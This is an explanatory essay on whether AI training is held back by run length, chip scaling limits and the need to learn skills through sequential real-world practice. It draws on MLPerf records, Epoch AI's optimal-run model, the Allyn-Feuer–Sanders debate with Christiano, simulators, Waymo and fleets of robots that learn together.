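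Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a single matrix multiplication on one chip takes 1 to 10 milliseconds in a real run, hundreds or thousands of times longer than the latency. Developers give each chip large matrices to multiply because an H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. If the matrices are smaller than about 900 numbers on a side, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

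Spreading a training run over more chips gives each chip less work and increases the traffic between chips. Once that traffic becomes the bottleneck, each additional chip adds less speed. In the cases that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe as typical, running ten times as fast would then take roughly 20 to 30 times as many chips. Once latency becomes the bottleneck, adding chips no longer speeds up the run.

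Current runs could be much shorter before any of this happened. On H100 chips, the two researchers expect efficiency to start falling when a three-month run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. In their simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available. The example run is about a thousand times smaller than that limit, so it could be about 32 times shorter than three months, or just under three days, on roughly 200,000 chips. This estimate is rough and ignores hardware failures, but data centres of that size already exist.

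### Speed records

The best public evidence that training is getting faster comes from MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The tests measure how quickly a system can train a model to a target quality (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*).

One test uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. In November 2025, NVIDIA reported reaching the test's target in 10 minutes on 5,120 chips, 2.7 times as fast as the previous best. By June 2026, Microsoft had cut the time to 7.07 minutes with 8,192 chips, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*.

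The second improvement came from using more chips. The first record took 51,200 chip-minutes and the second took about 57,900, or 13 percent more. The second run finished 1.4 times as fast with 1.6 times as many chips. Limits on batch size and data movement would produce this kind of diminishing return, though differences between the two systems may also have contributed.

Hardware and software are also improving. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its new Vera Rubin system was up to twice as fast as its predecessor, Blackwell Ultra. Hardwareluxx reports that better software alone made AMD chips about 20 percent faster and NVIDIA chips 20 to 85 percent faster, depending on the test. In the same round, Google completed a test of training on recorded data in 1.70 minutes with 8,192 of its own chips.

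The 7.07-minute test must cover only a small part of a full training run, so these times don't show how quickly a large model can be trained from scratch. By the 20-token rule, a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. To do that in 7.07 minutes, each of the 8,192 chips would need to perform nearly 6 × 10^18 FLOP a second, thousands of times the speed of an H100. MLCommons (2026) says that another test, for a model with 21 billion parameters, uses a "representative sliver" of the training to keep costs down.

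The November round also introduced a test of reinforcement learning for AI agents. Google reached the target on coding tasks in 18 minutes using 640 chips. New attempts at the tasks ran while the model was learning from earlier ones, so the training chips were idle less than 3 percent of the time. This overlap works well when attempts are short, but it can't remove the wait for an attempt that takes days.

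### Why runs have grown longer anyway

A developer with 200,000 chips could train the example model in three days, or use the same chips for a three-month run. The longer run does about 32 times as much computation. Under the 20-token rule, that is enough to train a model with five to six times as many parameters on five to six times as much text. Developers competing to have the best model have generally chosen the larger run.

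Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI. The rest has to come from more chips or better ones.

Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, took up to about 90 days to train. Leading companies rarely publish such figures, so the length of their latest runs is uncertain. Epoch AI found that training runs were getting 1.4 times as long each year. Extrapolating that trend gives 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies about seven and a half months at the end of 2026. However, the longest run in an earlier Epoch dataset, a run from 2019, lasted only six months.

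### When to start a run

A run can also be too long. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but waiting lets the developer buy better chips and use better training methods.

Suppose the effective computation that a dollar buys grows G-fold a year. "Effective" means that the figure includes better algorithms, which achieve the same result with fewer operations. The continuous growth rate is then g = ln G. If the run starts at time s and must end at time T, the total effective computation is proportional to

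F(s) = e^(gs) × (T − s)

The first factor is the quality of the chips and methods at the start, and the second is the length of the run. To find the best starting time, set the derivative to zero:

F′(s) = e^(gs) × [g(T − s) − 1] = 0

T − s = 1/g = 1/ln G

Delaying the start of a run by one day improves everything the run will do by a fraction g/365, but makes the run one day shorter. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years. Waiting helps only if the run is longer than that, because the lost day is then a smaller fraction of the run than g/365.

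In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware improved by a factor of 1.32 a year for the same money. For algorithms, they used an image recognition study that found a 44-fold improvement in seven years, or a factor of 1.72 a year. Multiplied together, these gave G = 2.28 and a best training run length of 1.22 years, or just under 15 months.

Epoch AI now puts hardware progress at a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithmic progress at a factor of 3. G is then 4.05:

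1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years = 8.6 months

Nearly all of the change comes from the new figure for algorithms. With the old figure for hardware, the best length would still be 8.7 months. The rate of algorithmic progress is also the main uncertainty. If algorithms improved twofold a year, the best length would be 12 months, and if they improved sixfold, it would be less than six months. So if AI systems start to speed up research on algorithms, this model predicts shorter runs.

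The exact figure makes the choice of length seem more important than it is. The table shows the effective computation that runs of different lengths would deliver by the same deadline, according to the formula.

| Length of run | Effective computation by the deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% of the maximum |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |

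A developer who trains for six months gives up only about 6 percent. But in this model, the shorter run starts later and ends on the same day, so the finished AI isn't ready any sooner. The shorter run also needs more chips at once.

If budgets are also growing, a developer has another reason to wait, and the 2022 growth rates give a run length of 6.5 months. This reason mostly disappears if the developer can add newly bought chips during the run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for that case, which gives 10.2 months. Developers who rent chips have a reason to make runs very short, since they can wait for prices to fall and then rent a huge number briefly. The critical batch size limits how short these runs can be.

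### Do developers really decide this way?

In 2023, a research project that Epoch staff mentored tested the model against 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest version of the limit, 5.4 months. But the project found little sign that developers were making the trade-off the model describes.

Developers do not seem to have timed their runs to get better hardware. The chips they used were on average about two and a half years old and delivered roughly half as much computation per dollar as the best available. Shorter runs in a given year did not tend to use better chips either. Longer runs delivered much more computation per dollar spent on hardware, so many developers could apparently have gained by training for longer.

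The project also questioned the model's assumptions. New generations of chips come out every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually brings no better hardware. A company can also use its chips for something else after the run, but the model includes their whole price in the cost of a single run. Researchers from the open-source group EleutherAI told the project that they didn't plan around future progress because it was too hard to predict.

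A developer can sometimes avoid choosing between an old run and a new one by saving a partly trained model and continuing with better chips or methods, but a fresh start can be far more efficient. OpenAI repeatedly modified its Dota 2 program while training it. When the company retrained the program from scratch with the final code, the new version needed only 20 percent as much training and won 98 percent of its games against the old one.

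Epoch replied that the argument still gives a plausible upper limit, even if it doesn't describe how developers decide. Epoch thinks developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it later. The data fit this more modest claim better, because a company under commercial pressure would stop earlier than the formula implies, and most runs have been much shorter than the limit.

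Epoch AI's current 90 percent range for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its range for the date when actual runs reach the limit is August 2025 to September 2029. Once they do, developers could no longer increase computation by training for longer. To keep computation growing at the same rate, they would have to expand their data centres faster or spread each run over several of them.

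## The argument that skills must be learned one experience after another

With enough chips, a developer could train a large language model on recorded text in a few days. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that general AI also needs skills that people learn only through years of practice. A machine that learned them the same way would take about as long as a person, no matter how fast its chips were.

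### The argument step by step

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. People learn almost every important skill by acting, seeing the result and adjusting.
2. Each attempt builds on the result of the last, so the attempts must happen in order.
3. The world sets how long each attempt takes.
4. Faster chips, or more of them, therefore do little to shorten the learning.
5. People need 20 to 30 years of such learning before they can do complex skilled work, so a machine would need about as long.

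To show how much people depend on practice, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine a child who grows up strapped to a chair. The child can't move, touch anything or deal with other people, and only takes in films, sounds, tastes and massage. Perhaps some combination of these would produce an adult who could stand up, walk away, speak, write and go to college. Finding that combination would be hard, they say, because children learn to walk by walking and to talk by talking, and each skill helps with later ones.

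They illustrate the wait between attempts with a chef who bakes a hundred soufflés, improving the technique after each one. An AI chef might work out faster why a soufflé collapsed, but the next one would still need its full time in the oven.

They also doubt that a machine could get by with much less practice. They argue that evolution has put people under strong pressure to develop quickly, yet people still take many times longer to grow up than almost any other animal. People also already learn far more from a few examples than existing AI does.

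Suppose that by 2043 researchers have a program that learns as well as a person, and the hardware to run it. If the program needs 30 years of practice, the first AI chemists and lawyers will be ready in 2073. Developers would have to wait only once for each skill, because they can copy a trained program. They could send copies of one AI high school graduate to study every college subject at once, and a drug company could employ hundreds of copies of one AI medicinal chemist. If school lasts until age 18, a degree takes four more years, and a doctorate takes another five, the wait is 27 years, however many such professions the copies learn.

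Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give developers a 40 percent chance of finding a way for machines to learn faster than humans by 2043, assuming the basic algorithms for general AI already exist by then, and say this may be too high. They drop this step from their forecast for 2100, because a machine invented in 2060 or even 2070 could learn at human speed and still be ready by 2100.

In the summary, developers must find a way for AI to learn faster than people, but in the full text they must find a way to train AI without practice in sequence. The first is easier, because a machine could learn faster than people while still having every experience in order. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 waking hours in 20 years, and a machine that never slept would get through the same number in just over 13 years.

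### Exceptions the authors allow

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that some practice can happen in parallel. They picture a skill as a tree of smaller skills, in which a learner can explore many branches at once but can't easily speed up a long one. A cook searching blindly through ratios of ingredients can use many kitchens at once, but experiments that each depend on the last result are harder to split up.

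Finding the right oven temperature shows how much extra kitchens help. Suppose the right temperature lies within a 100-degree range, the chef wants to find it to within one degree, and each soufflé shows whether its oven was too hot or too cool. With one oven, the chef can halve the range each time by trying the middle temperature. With nine ovens, the chef can try nine evenly spaced temperatures at once, which cuts the range to a tenth.

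| Ovens | Rounds in a row | Soufflés baked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

Testing recipes in several ovens at once saves time but wastes soufflés, and the waste grows quickly as there is more to adjust. With five ingredients and ten possible amounts of each, trying every combination would take 100,000 soufflés. A chef who learns from each result needs far fewer, but has to bake at least some of them one after another.

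Some lessons also depend on another person's time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention a manager explaining the rules for restocking shelves, which a machine can't learn faster than the manager talks. But this delay is short, and copies of the machine in a thousand shops could listen to a thousand managers on the same afternoon.

The paper suggests three ways of avoiding decades of practice. Developers could build realistic simulations of the tasks for the AI to practise in, although there are many tasks and some are hard to simulate. They could record people at work on an enormous scale and train on the recordings, much as they already train on text. Or they could let many agents practise in the real world at once while sharing and updating a single model, although a hundred kitchens might then all use the same bad recipe before the model learns from any of them.

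Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think success is unlikely partly because game-playing programs that practised against themselves did better than programs trained only on the largest collections of human games. They expect the same to hold for work, where the tasks are also more numerous and harder to define. But some game-playing programs have combined the two methods. AlphaStar, for example, learned StarCraft by imitating human games and then practising.

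They also question whether developers would look for a shortcut if slow, human-style teaching was certain to work within a generation. This objection is weak, because a company that could produce AI chemists in three years would have little reason to wait 30.

### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano challenged the argument in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper. He assumed for the sake of argument that an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, and concluded that it would probably finish training in less than two years.

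He wrote that people can learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and the forecast covered 20 years. Someone who already has the basics can learn a new skill, such as operating an unfamiliar machine, in tens of hours.

The tens of hours are realistic, but they don't include the years of experience that come before. The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1* contrasts the few dozen hours in which a teenager learns to drive with the billions of miles of data behind self-driving cars. Steven Byrnes answered that the comparison is unfair because the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. Christiano made some allowance for this, since he expected an AI to start a new task with background learned from predicting how objects and experts behave, from virtual environments and from shorter physical tasks. If he is right, the long preparation happens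 once, and each further skill adds days or weeks.

Even the preparation may not take 20 to 30 years. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes points out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, even though they have not spent every minute of their lives learning efficiently.

Christiano also pointed out that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once. He thought it extremely likely that 10,000 copies would cut the time spent learning in sequence at least tenfold. Reinforcement learning already runs many attempts in parallel. He argued that the slow growth of human children is not evidence against this speedup, since evolution had no way to pool what separate brains learn.

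By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain from 10,000 copies is possible only if no more than about a tenth of the learning has to happen in strict order. For a 20-year upbringing, that is at most two years of lessons that can't overlap. Nobody has measured the real share. The estimate is plausible for a broad education made up of many subjects, but less so for a single skill in which every attempt changes the next.

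Christiano's most specific estimate came from existing reinforcement learning. He extrapolated that an AI might need about 10,000 episodes in a row, with a huge number of others running alongside them. If each takes an hour, the practice time is

10,000 rounds × 1 hour = 10,000 hours, or about 417 days

The delay depends equally on the number of rounds and the length of each. If an attempt took a day, the same 10,000 rounds would last 27 years, and the original argument would be right about the delay. Christiano found it hard to think of a physical task that gives no useful feedback within an hour. That is reasonable for driving, cooking or assembling furniture. But a farmer deciding when to sow may wait weeks to see whether the seeds have come up, and must wait until the harvest to know the yield.

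His last point was that an AI could learn to do research and development in two years, even if it had only one copy and learned everything in order. People take about 20 years, he wrote, but AI systems work at about ten times human speed, and most of the environments needed for software and hardware research can also run at least ten times faster. His assumption about speed of thought is plausible, since language models already write much faster than people. His assumption about environments is more doubtful because, although a researcher can test a short program in seconds, a new chip has to be made in a factory before anyone can test it.

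If AI learned to do research that quickly, it could help find faster ways to learn everything else. Christiano considered this the main reason to expect general AI sooner. But he thought AI would probably transform the economy well before it matched people at learning from little experience.

He also objected to treating slow learning as a yes-or-no condition in a chain of probabilities. Slow learning delays general AI without making it impossible, and a 10-year delay means something different if the algorithms arrive in 2028 than if they arrive in 2040. To find out what the authors meant, he suggested a possible version of their view: a 20 percent chance of more than 20 years of delay, a 30 percent chance of 10 to 20 years, a 40 percent chance of one to 10 years and a 10 percent chance of less than a year. A forecast in this form would be easier to check than a single figure of 40 percent.

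### Sanders's answers

Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the paper, agreed with much of this. He replied that if general AI already existed, slow learning would not prevent it from taking over most work by 2043. Slow learning becomes a more serious limit the later general AI arrives. If it came in 2038, there would be only about four years to train it for nearly every human task.

That is a large concession, because it makes the argument depend on when the hardware arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the hardware for human-scale AI only shortly before 2043, largely because they assume that a brain does far more computation than in most other estimates. If the hardware comes earlier, there is more time to practise. If Christiano is right that training would take less than two years, even hardware that arrived in 2038 would be early enough.

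Sanders did not accept the two-year figure. He pointed out that companies very rarely appoint a chief executive with so little experience, however intelligent and well read the candidate is. Some of the reasons may be irrational, but the job also requires skills that people refine over many years, such as building relationships with customers, suppliers and employees. An AI would need to learn these skills faster than a person does. He could imagine it doing so by simulating how people respond to different ways of talking to them, or by working as a manager in 1,000 companies and combining what it learned.

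He disagreed mainly about the real world. He argued that ten thousand copies may not help where a computer can't simulate reality well and feedback is expensive. For instance, self-driving companies still had to send fleets onto the roads because their simulations were imperfect. When a system has to learn from the consequences of its own earlier actions, that part of its training has to happen in order.

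Sanders also distinguished this from the length of a training run. He wrote that learning is slow because of the repeated cycle of putting a system into an environment, gathering data, training on it and sending the system out again with a new plan for collecting data. If a company needed 20 such rounds and each took three months in the field, the process would take five years even if every training run finished instantly.

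This version of the argument is stronger than the soufflé example because it doesn't require a machine to learn from one experience at a time. A company can send out a thousand robots in each round and still have to wait for the results before it knows what to try next. Faster chips shorten the training run but not the wait, which makes up most of the development cycle.

One of Sanders's examples was a swimming instructor. He struggled to imagine how a program could become the world's best by practising on huge numbers of children in parallel, although he allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination. He then suggested that AI could get around the problem by first becoming excellent at AI research, using that to become excellent at many other tasks, and transferring what it had learned to teaching children to swim, without any child drowning.

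The swimming-instructor example illustrates danger more than a need to learn in sequence. A thousand instructors could teach in a thousand pools at once, but nobody would let a program learn by making serious mistakes with children. Human instructors don't learn that way either. They already know how to swim and how to talk to children, and they begin under supervision. An AI would need similar background knowledge before it could safely train in the water, and might then need little practice there.

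Sanders conceded that he saw no insurmountable barrier to fast learning and was open to a figure higher than 40 percent, though he said Allyn-Feuer was somewhat more pessimistic. Sanders also agreed that the step would be much easier if early general AI needed very little experience, but he would not accept that fast learning was certain. When a commenter noted that language models already learn faster than people, Sanders replied that this was true of some models and some skills, but that it didn't follow for all of them.

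### Order and quantity

Some skills, such as reading X-rays, take people years to learn mainly because there are so many examples to see. One patient's scan does not depend on how the trainee judged the previous one, so a program can study a million scans in parallel.

Even so, such a skill can be slow to automate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recall that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, because it would get far more experience. By 2023 radiologists were using AI tools regularly but were still in short supply. Kevin Fischer, who developed one of the first such products to win approval, gave several reasons. A radiologist can recognise a rare condition after seeing it once, hospitals differ and guard their data, and much of the job consists of talking to other doctors. None of these obstacles comes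 from having to practise in sequence, so AI may take years to master a job for other reasons.

Other skills depend on order because the learner's actions determine what happens next. In a negotiation, a poor opening offer gets a different reply than a good one, and the negotiator has to learn how to continue from there. Recordings of other people's negotiations help, but they may not include the situations the learner's own mistakes create. For the same reason, a program that imitates expert drivers may have few examples of how to recover after drifting out of its lane.

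Many skills require both parallel and sequential learning. Someone learning a language needs thousands of words, most of which can be learned in any order, but also needs conversations in which each reply depends on the last. Extra copies of an AI can learn the words in parallel and hold many conversations at once, but they can't make the other person reply sooner.

Byrnes considered an extreme case in which general AI could be built only by having a robot spend tens of thousands of hours handling objects and talking to people, with no way to share the experience among copies. Faster computers would not help in that case, but 30,000 hours without a break would still take less than three and a half years. He thought the case highly unlikely, partly because people with a lifetime of real-world experience quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, and he expected skills learned in virtual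 reality to transfer to the real world too.

Byrnes later imagined ten copies of a model with the abilities of an eight-year-old, each spending an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking programme or building a virtual sandcastle. He was cautiously optimistic that developers could then combine everything the copies had learned into one model, provided that the subjects were different enough and the copies merged often. But people have to learn multiplication before exponentiation, and he did not know whether parallel experience would reduce 30 years to 15, to five or to two.

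A long sequence of learning steps can be finished quickly if each step is short. Olmo 3 went through nearly 690,000 updates in a row in 44.5 days, while a person who learned one lesson every waking hour would get through only about 117,000 in 20 years. Each update took seconds because the text was already on the computer. Practice takes years only when there are many rounds and each round is slow. In the soufflé example, each round is slow but there are few of them. If each soufflé takes an hour, a hundred in a row take a little over four days.

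### What training on recorded text has shown

A language model learning from recorded text, much like the child in the chair, can't act, ask a question or try anything out. Yet models trained mostly this way can write, translate and program, so the claim that a learner must practise almost every important skill was too broad, at least for machines.

Text can stand in for practice because it records the results of other people's practice. A cookbook writer may have baked a hundred soufflés one after another to arrive at a recipe, but a reader can start from that recipe without repeating the sequence. Text is a weaker substitute where people know more than they write down, for example about how stiff the egg whites should feel.

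Training still includes practice, however. Olmo 3 improved with another 21 days of reinforcement learning, which fits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's view that acting and getting feedback teach things that recordings don't. Their figure of 20 to 30 years fits much less well, because the practice took only weeks. Computers could provide the tasks and score most of the attempts without waiting for the outside world.

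Mathematics shows how far this combination can go. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a development on the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. OpenAI was about ten years old, whereas most people who do mathematics at that level have spent at least 20 years learning it. But mathematics is an especially favourable case, because it has a large written record and a reader or a program can check results without an experiment.

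For general AI that only has to do cognitive work, 40 percent now looks too low, because much of that work is recorded in writing and a computer can score a good part of it quickly. The progress of language models is weaker evidence under Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's stricter standard, which includes physical work at the cost of human labor. We can infer little from it about jobs in which people rarely write down what they do, results come slowly and mistakes hurt someone.

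In their forecast, the chance of general AI by 2043 would rise from 0.4 percent to 1 percent if developers were certain to find a way around slow practice. Without the conditions about running costs, robots and mass production, the same certainty would raise the chance from about 9 percent to about 23 percent.

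## Speeding up experience with simulators and many copies

The most direct way around slow practice is to move it into a simulator, a program that stands in for the world so that a model can practise faster than real time. As the contrast that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew between chess and driving suggests, this works on two conditions. A computer must be able to model the situation cheaply, including how it responds to the learner's actions, and to compute the score cheaply. A developer can then buy experience with chips:

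hours of experience per clock hour = number of copies × speed of each copy

A thousand copies of an agent, each running in a simulator at ten times real time, gather 10,000 hours of experience in an hour, which is more than a year's worth. But extra copies don't help when each attempt builds on the last.

### Games

Board games meet both conditions perfectly, since a chess program can contain all the rules of the game. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, or about 1,360 games a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

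AlphaZero learned much less from each game than people do. A grandmaster who has played 44,000 games has played only a thousandth as many as AlphaZero did in training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that playing more games can make up for this inefficiency when each game takes almost no resources.

The same method worked for video games, although they are slower to compute. Each version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in January 2019, played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days of training, or up to about 5,200 times faster than real time. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 that April, had played about 45,000 years of the game over ten months, or about 54,000 times faster than real time. Most of the speedup came from running thousands of matches at once.

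### Walking robots

A simulator for walking can be fairly rough, because the robot's body consists mostly of rigid parts and only the feet touch anything. Scoring is also easy, since the program can measure how far the simulated robot has moved and check whether it has fallen over.

In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20 minutes. The researchers then used the trained controller to make a real robot walk.

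Simulated friction and motor strength never quite match those of the real machine. Developers therefore vary both from one simulated robot to the next and give the robots random pushes. A controller that copes with the whole range will probably cope with the real values if they fall within that range.

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still saw walking as a hard problem for robots. They described a DeepMind project in which a small humanoid robot learned to play football, mostly in an accurate simulation. It was the best result for that type of robot, but the robot often tripped on flat ground and walked much more slowly than an animal of its size. The most agile robots, from Boston Dynamics, relied on hand-written control programs. In 2025, the roboticist Ken Goldberg wrote in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that simulated data works well for robots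 that fly, walk or even do backflips.

### Driving

Driving only partly meets the two conditions. A computer can easily simulate a car and a street, but other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians are harder to model. A real collision would be a very informative score, but collecting many of them would be dangerous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that every large self-driving company supplements its road data with simulation. They add that a simulation is only as good as its model of reality, and that a good model of reality is a large part of what the car has to learn.

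Companies therefore had to send out fleets of cars, which took years and cost billions of dollars. In 2023, their slow progress was some of the strongest evidence that slow feedback holds AI back. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had worked for 14 years without matching human drivers, while a teenager learns to drive in tens of hours. Uber, Lyft and Argo AI had all given up.

Waymo's cars have since become safer than human drivers in the cities where they operate. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. About every four minutes, it drives 1,500 miles, which is as far as a teenager drives in 50 hours of practice at 30 miles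 an hour.

Over the 271.3 million miles, the cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 841 fewer crashes with any reported injury, a drop of 82 percent.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data for others to check. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excludes freeways from them. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Remote operators also occasionally guide the cars through situations they don't recognise.

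The 2023 claim that driving was still beyond AI is therefore out of date, at least for mapped cities, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also wrote that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. Their point about slow feedback has held up better, since Waymo needed well over a decade and a large fleet to develop its driving system, while AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours.

It is uncertain how much of that time was spent waiting to gather experience on real roads. Christiano blamed the delay mainly on algorithms that learned far less efficiently than people, and better algorithms would have needed fewer miles. Driving shows that AI can take a long time to learn a real-world skill, but it doesn't show that learning such skills has to be slow.

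Waymo's expansion shows how quickly a skill can spread once a program has learned it. By July 2026, anyone could hail a Waymo car in more than ten cities. The company was also preparing to go driverless in four more and adapting its software to a new Hyundai model (Waymo's news page). In Houston, the service opened to everyone six months after the first public rides.

Safe driving alone would not meet the stricter definition of general AI, which requires work at human cost or less. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but it now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Empty miles may provide experience, but they also make each ride more expensive.

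### The 100,000-year data gap

Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving or walking. Goldberg explains that a grip depends on changing contacts between surfaces, tiny deformations of the material, and friction caused by microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulations of these tasks look realistic but get the physics slightly wrong, so robots that succeed in them often fail with real objects.

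Without a reliable simulator, developers need recordings of real movements. The traditional method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains why this is hard to scale. Each hour of data takes a robot and a person. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes their movements clumsy, and only some of the recordings are useful.

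Goldberg compared the results with the data language models get from the internet. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. Listening to Olmo 3's training text alone would take nearly 80,000 years. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of data, which a team had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

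This was more a provocation than a forecast. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, and recommends building them by combining AI with conventional engineering. This can make robots reliable enough to sell, and the robots then collect data as they work, which can be used to improve them. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. But sorting packages is a narrow job, and a general robot needs data from many kinds of tasks.

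Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for data-driven methods in a debate that Goldberg moderated, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. The growth of datasets since then supports their view. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes about 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of robot. Other developers recorded people instead of robots. The company Generalist put sensors on people's hands and collected half a million hours of everyday activities. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), people used hand-held grippers that resemble a robot's. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained on first-person video.

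| Dataset | What it records | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known to Goldberg, 2025 | Robots under remote control | about 8,800 | 1 |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, January 2026 | Robots of nine kinds | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | People wearing sensors | 500,000 | 57 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, July 2026 | People with hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
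| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | First-person video of people | 1,000,000 | 114 |

The gap has shrunk in about a year from a factor of 100,000 to about 900, if recordings of people count. If only varied data from robots counts, the gap is still a factor of more than 40,000, even with the 20,000-hour dataset.

Recordings of people seem to help. Dyna Robotics says in a press release that using more of them raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent, with no change to the later training on robots. The Xiaomi team published more detail. After training on the recordings and about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from robots, its model learned four difficult tasks from less than ten hours of data each and succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier model, π0.5.

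The same team tested whether data or model size limited performance more. It trained one model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of a 20,000-hour sample. With the two smaller amounts, the model's errors on new recordings fell at first and then rose, a sign that it was memorising the training data. With the larger amounts, the errors kept falling. Making the model four times as large helped less than adding data. Faster chips would therefore have done little for this model without more recordings.

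Chips did help prepare the data. The team had an AI model describe 100,000 hours of movements in words because people would have taken far too long. The model took about two weeks.

A data gap measured in years of experience would take much less calendar time to close, because many people can record at once without waiting for one another. Goldberg's 100,000 years come to about 880 million hours, which a million people recording five hours a day would produce in about six months, though paying and equipping them would be a huge undertaking.

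### Robots that practise together

Recordings don't include a robot's own mistakes, so the robot also has to practise. Because practice at handling objects mostly has to happen in real time, developers have turned to fleets of robots that share one policy, the trained model that chooses their movements.

The largest published experiment used 96 robots (*Learning from Fleet Experience*, 2026). The robots started with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections, then practised on their own. People only reset the workspace and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

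Marking an attempt as a failure doesn't identify the movement the robot should have made, so the team looked for it in other robots' successful attempts. If a robot fumbles a phone while putting it in the box, for example, the computer takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It then searches the successful attempts for similar moments, typically picks the ten closest matches, and trains the policy more often on what the robots did in those moments.

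The team then tested the policy 120 times per task on two robots not used to collect the training data. Failures at packing phones fell from 25 to 2, raising the success rate from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. Across five tasks, success rates ranged from 93.3 to 99.2 percent.

On average, a robot in the fleet broke down every 22 minutes, and each robot broke down about once every 35 hours. The other robots kept working, so the fleet lost only 1.3 percent of its total robot time to faults.

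Larger fleets generally produced better policies in this experiment, but each robot practised for the same time, so larger fleets also had more total experience. *SOP* (2026) measured speed more directly, with up to four robots. The time needed to reach a given success rate fell almost in proportion to the number of robots, and training took hours instead of days. People stepped in to correct robots that were about to fail.

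Fleets can also learn several jobs at once. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared a policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and reached an average success rate of 95 percent. The largest gains came on the longest tasks, which took three to five minutes.

### What many copies gain and lose

Robots that share a policy all act on the same parameters until the next update reaches them. Suppose a task takes three minutes and the policy needs 200 updates, each based on 100 attempts. If the robots need no breaks and the updates themselves take no time, the practice takes this long:

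| Robots | Attempts in a row per update | Total practice time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 42 days |
| 10 | 10 | 4.2 days |
| 100 | 1 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 hours |

Each additional robot saves time, up to 100 robots. Beyond that, more robots save time only if larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, and the critical batch size limits that reduction.

A hundred robots making one attempt each also learn less than an ideal single learner would from 100 attempts in a row. The single learner would improve after every attempt, so it could use the hundredth to test what it had learned from the first 99. The robots all start with the same skills, so their attempts all have the same flaws.

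In return, the fleet encounters more variety. An accident that happens once in 1,000 hours would happen to one robot about every six weeks, but to a fleet of 1,000 about every hour. Robots in different places also handle different objects under different lighting, and small mechanical differences between them keep the policy from depending on one machine's quirks.

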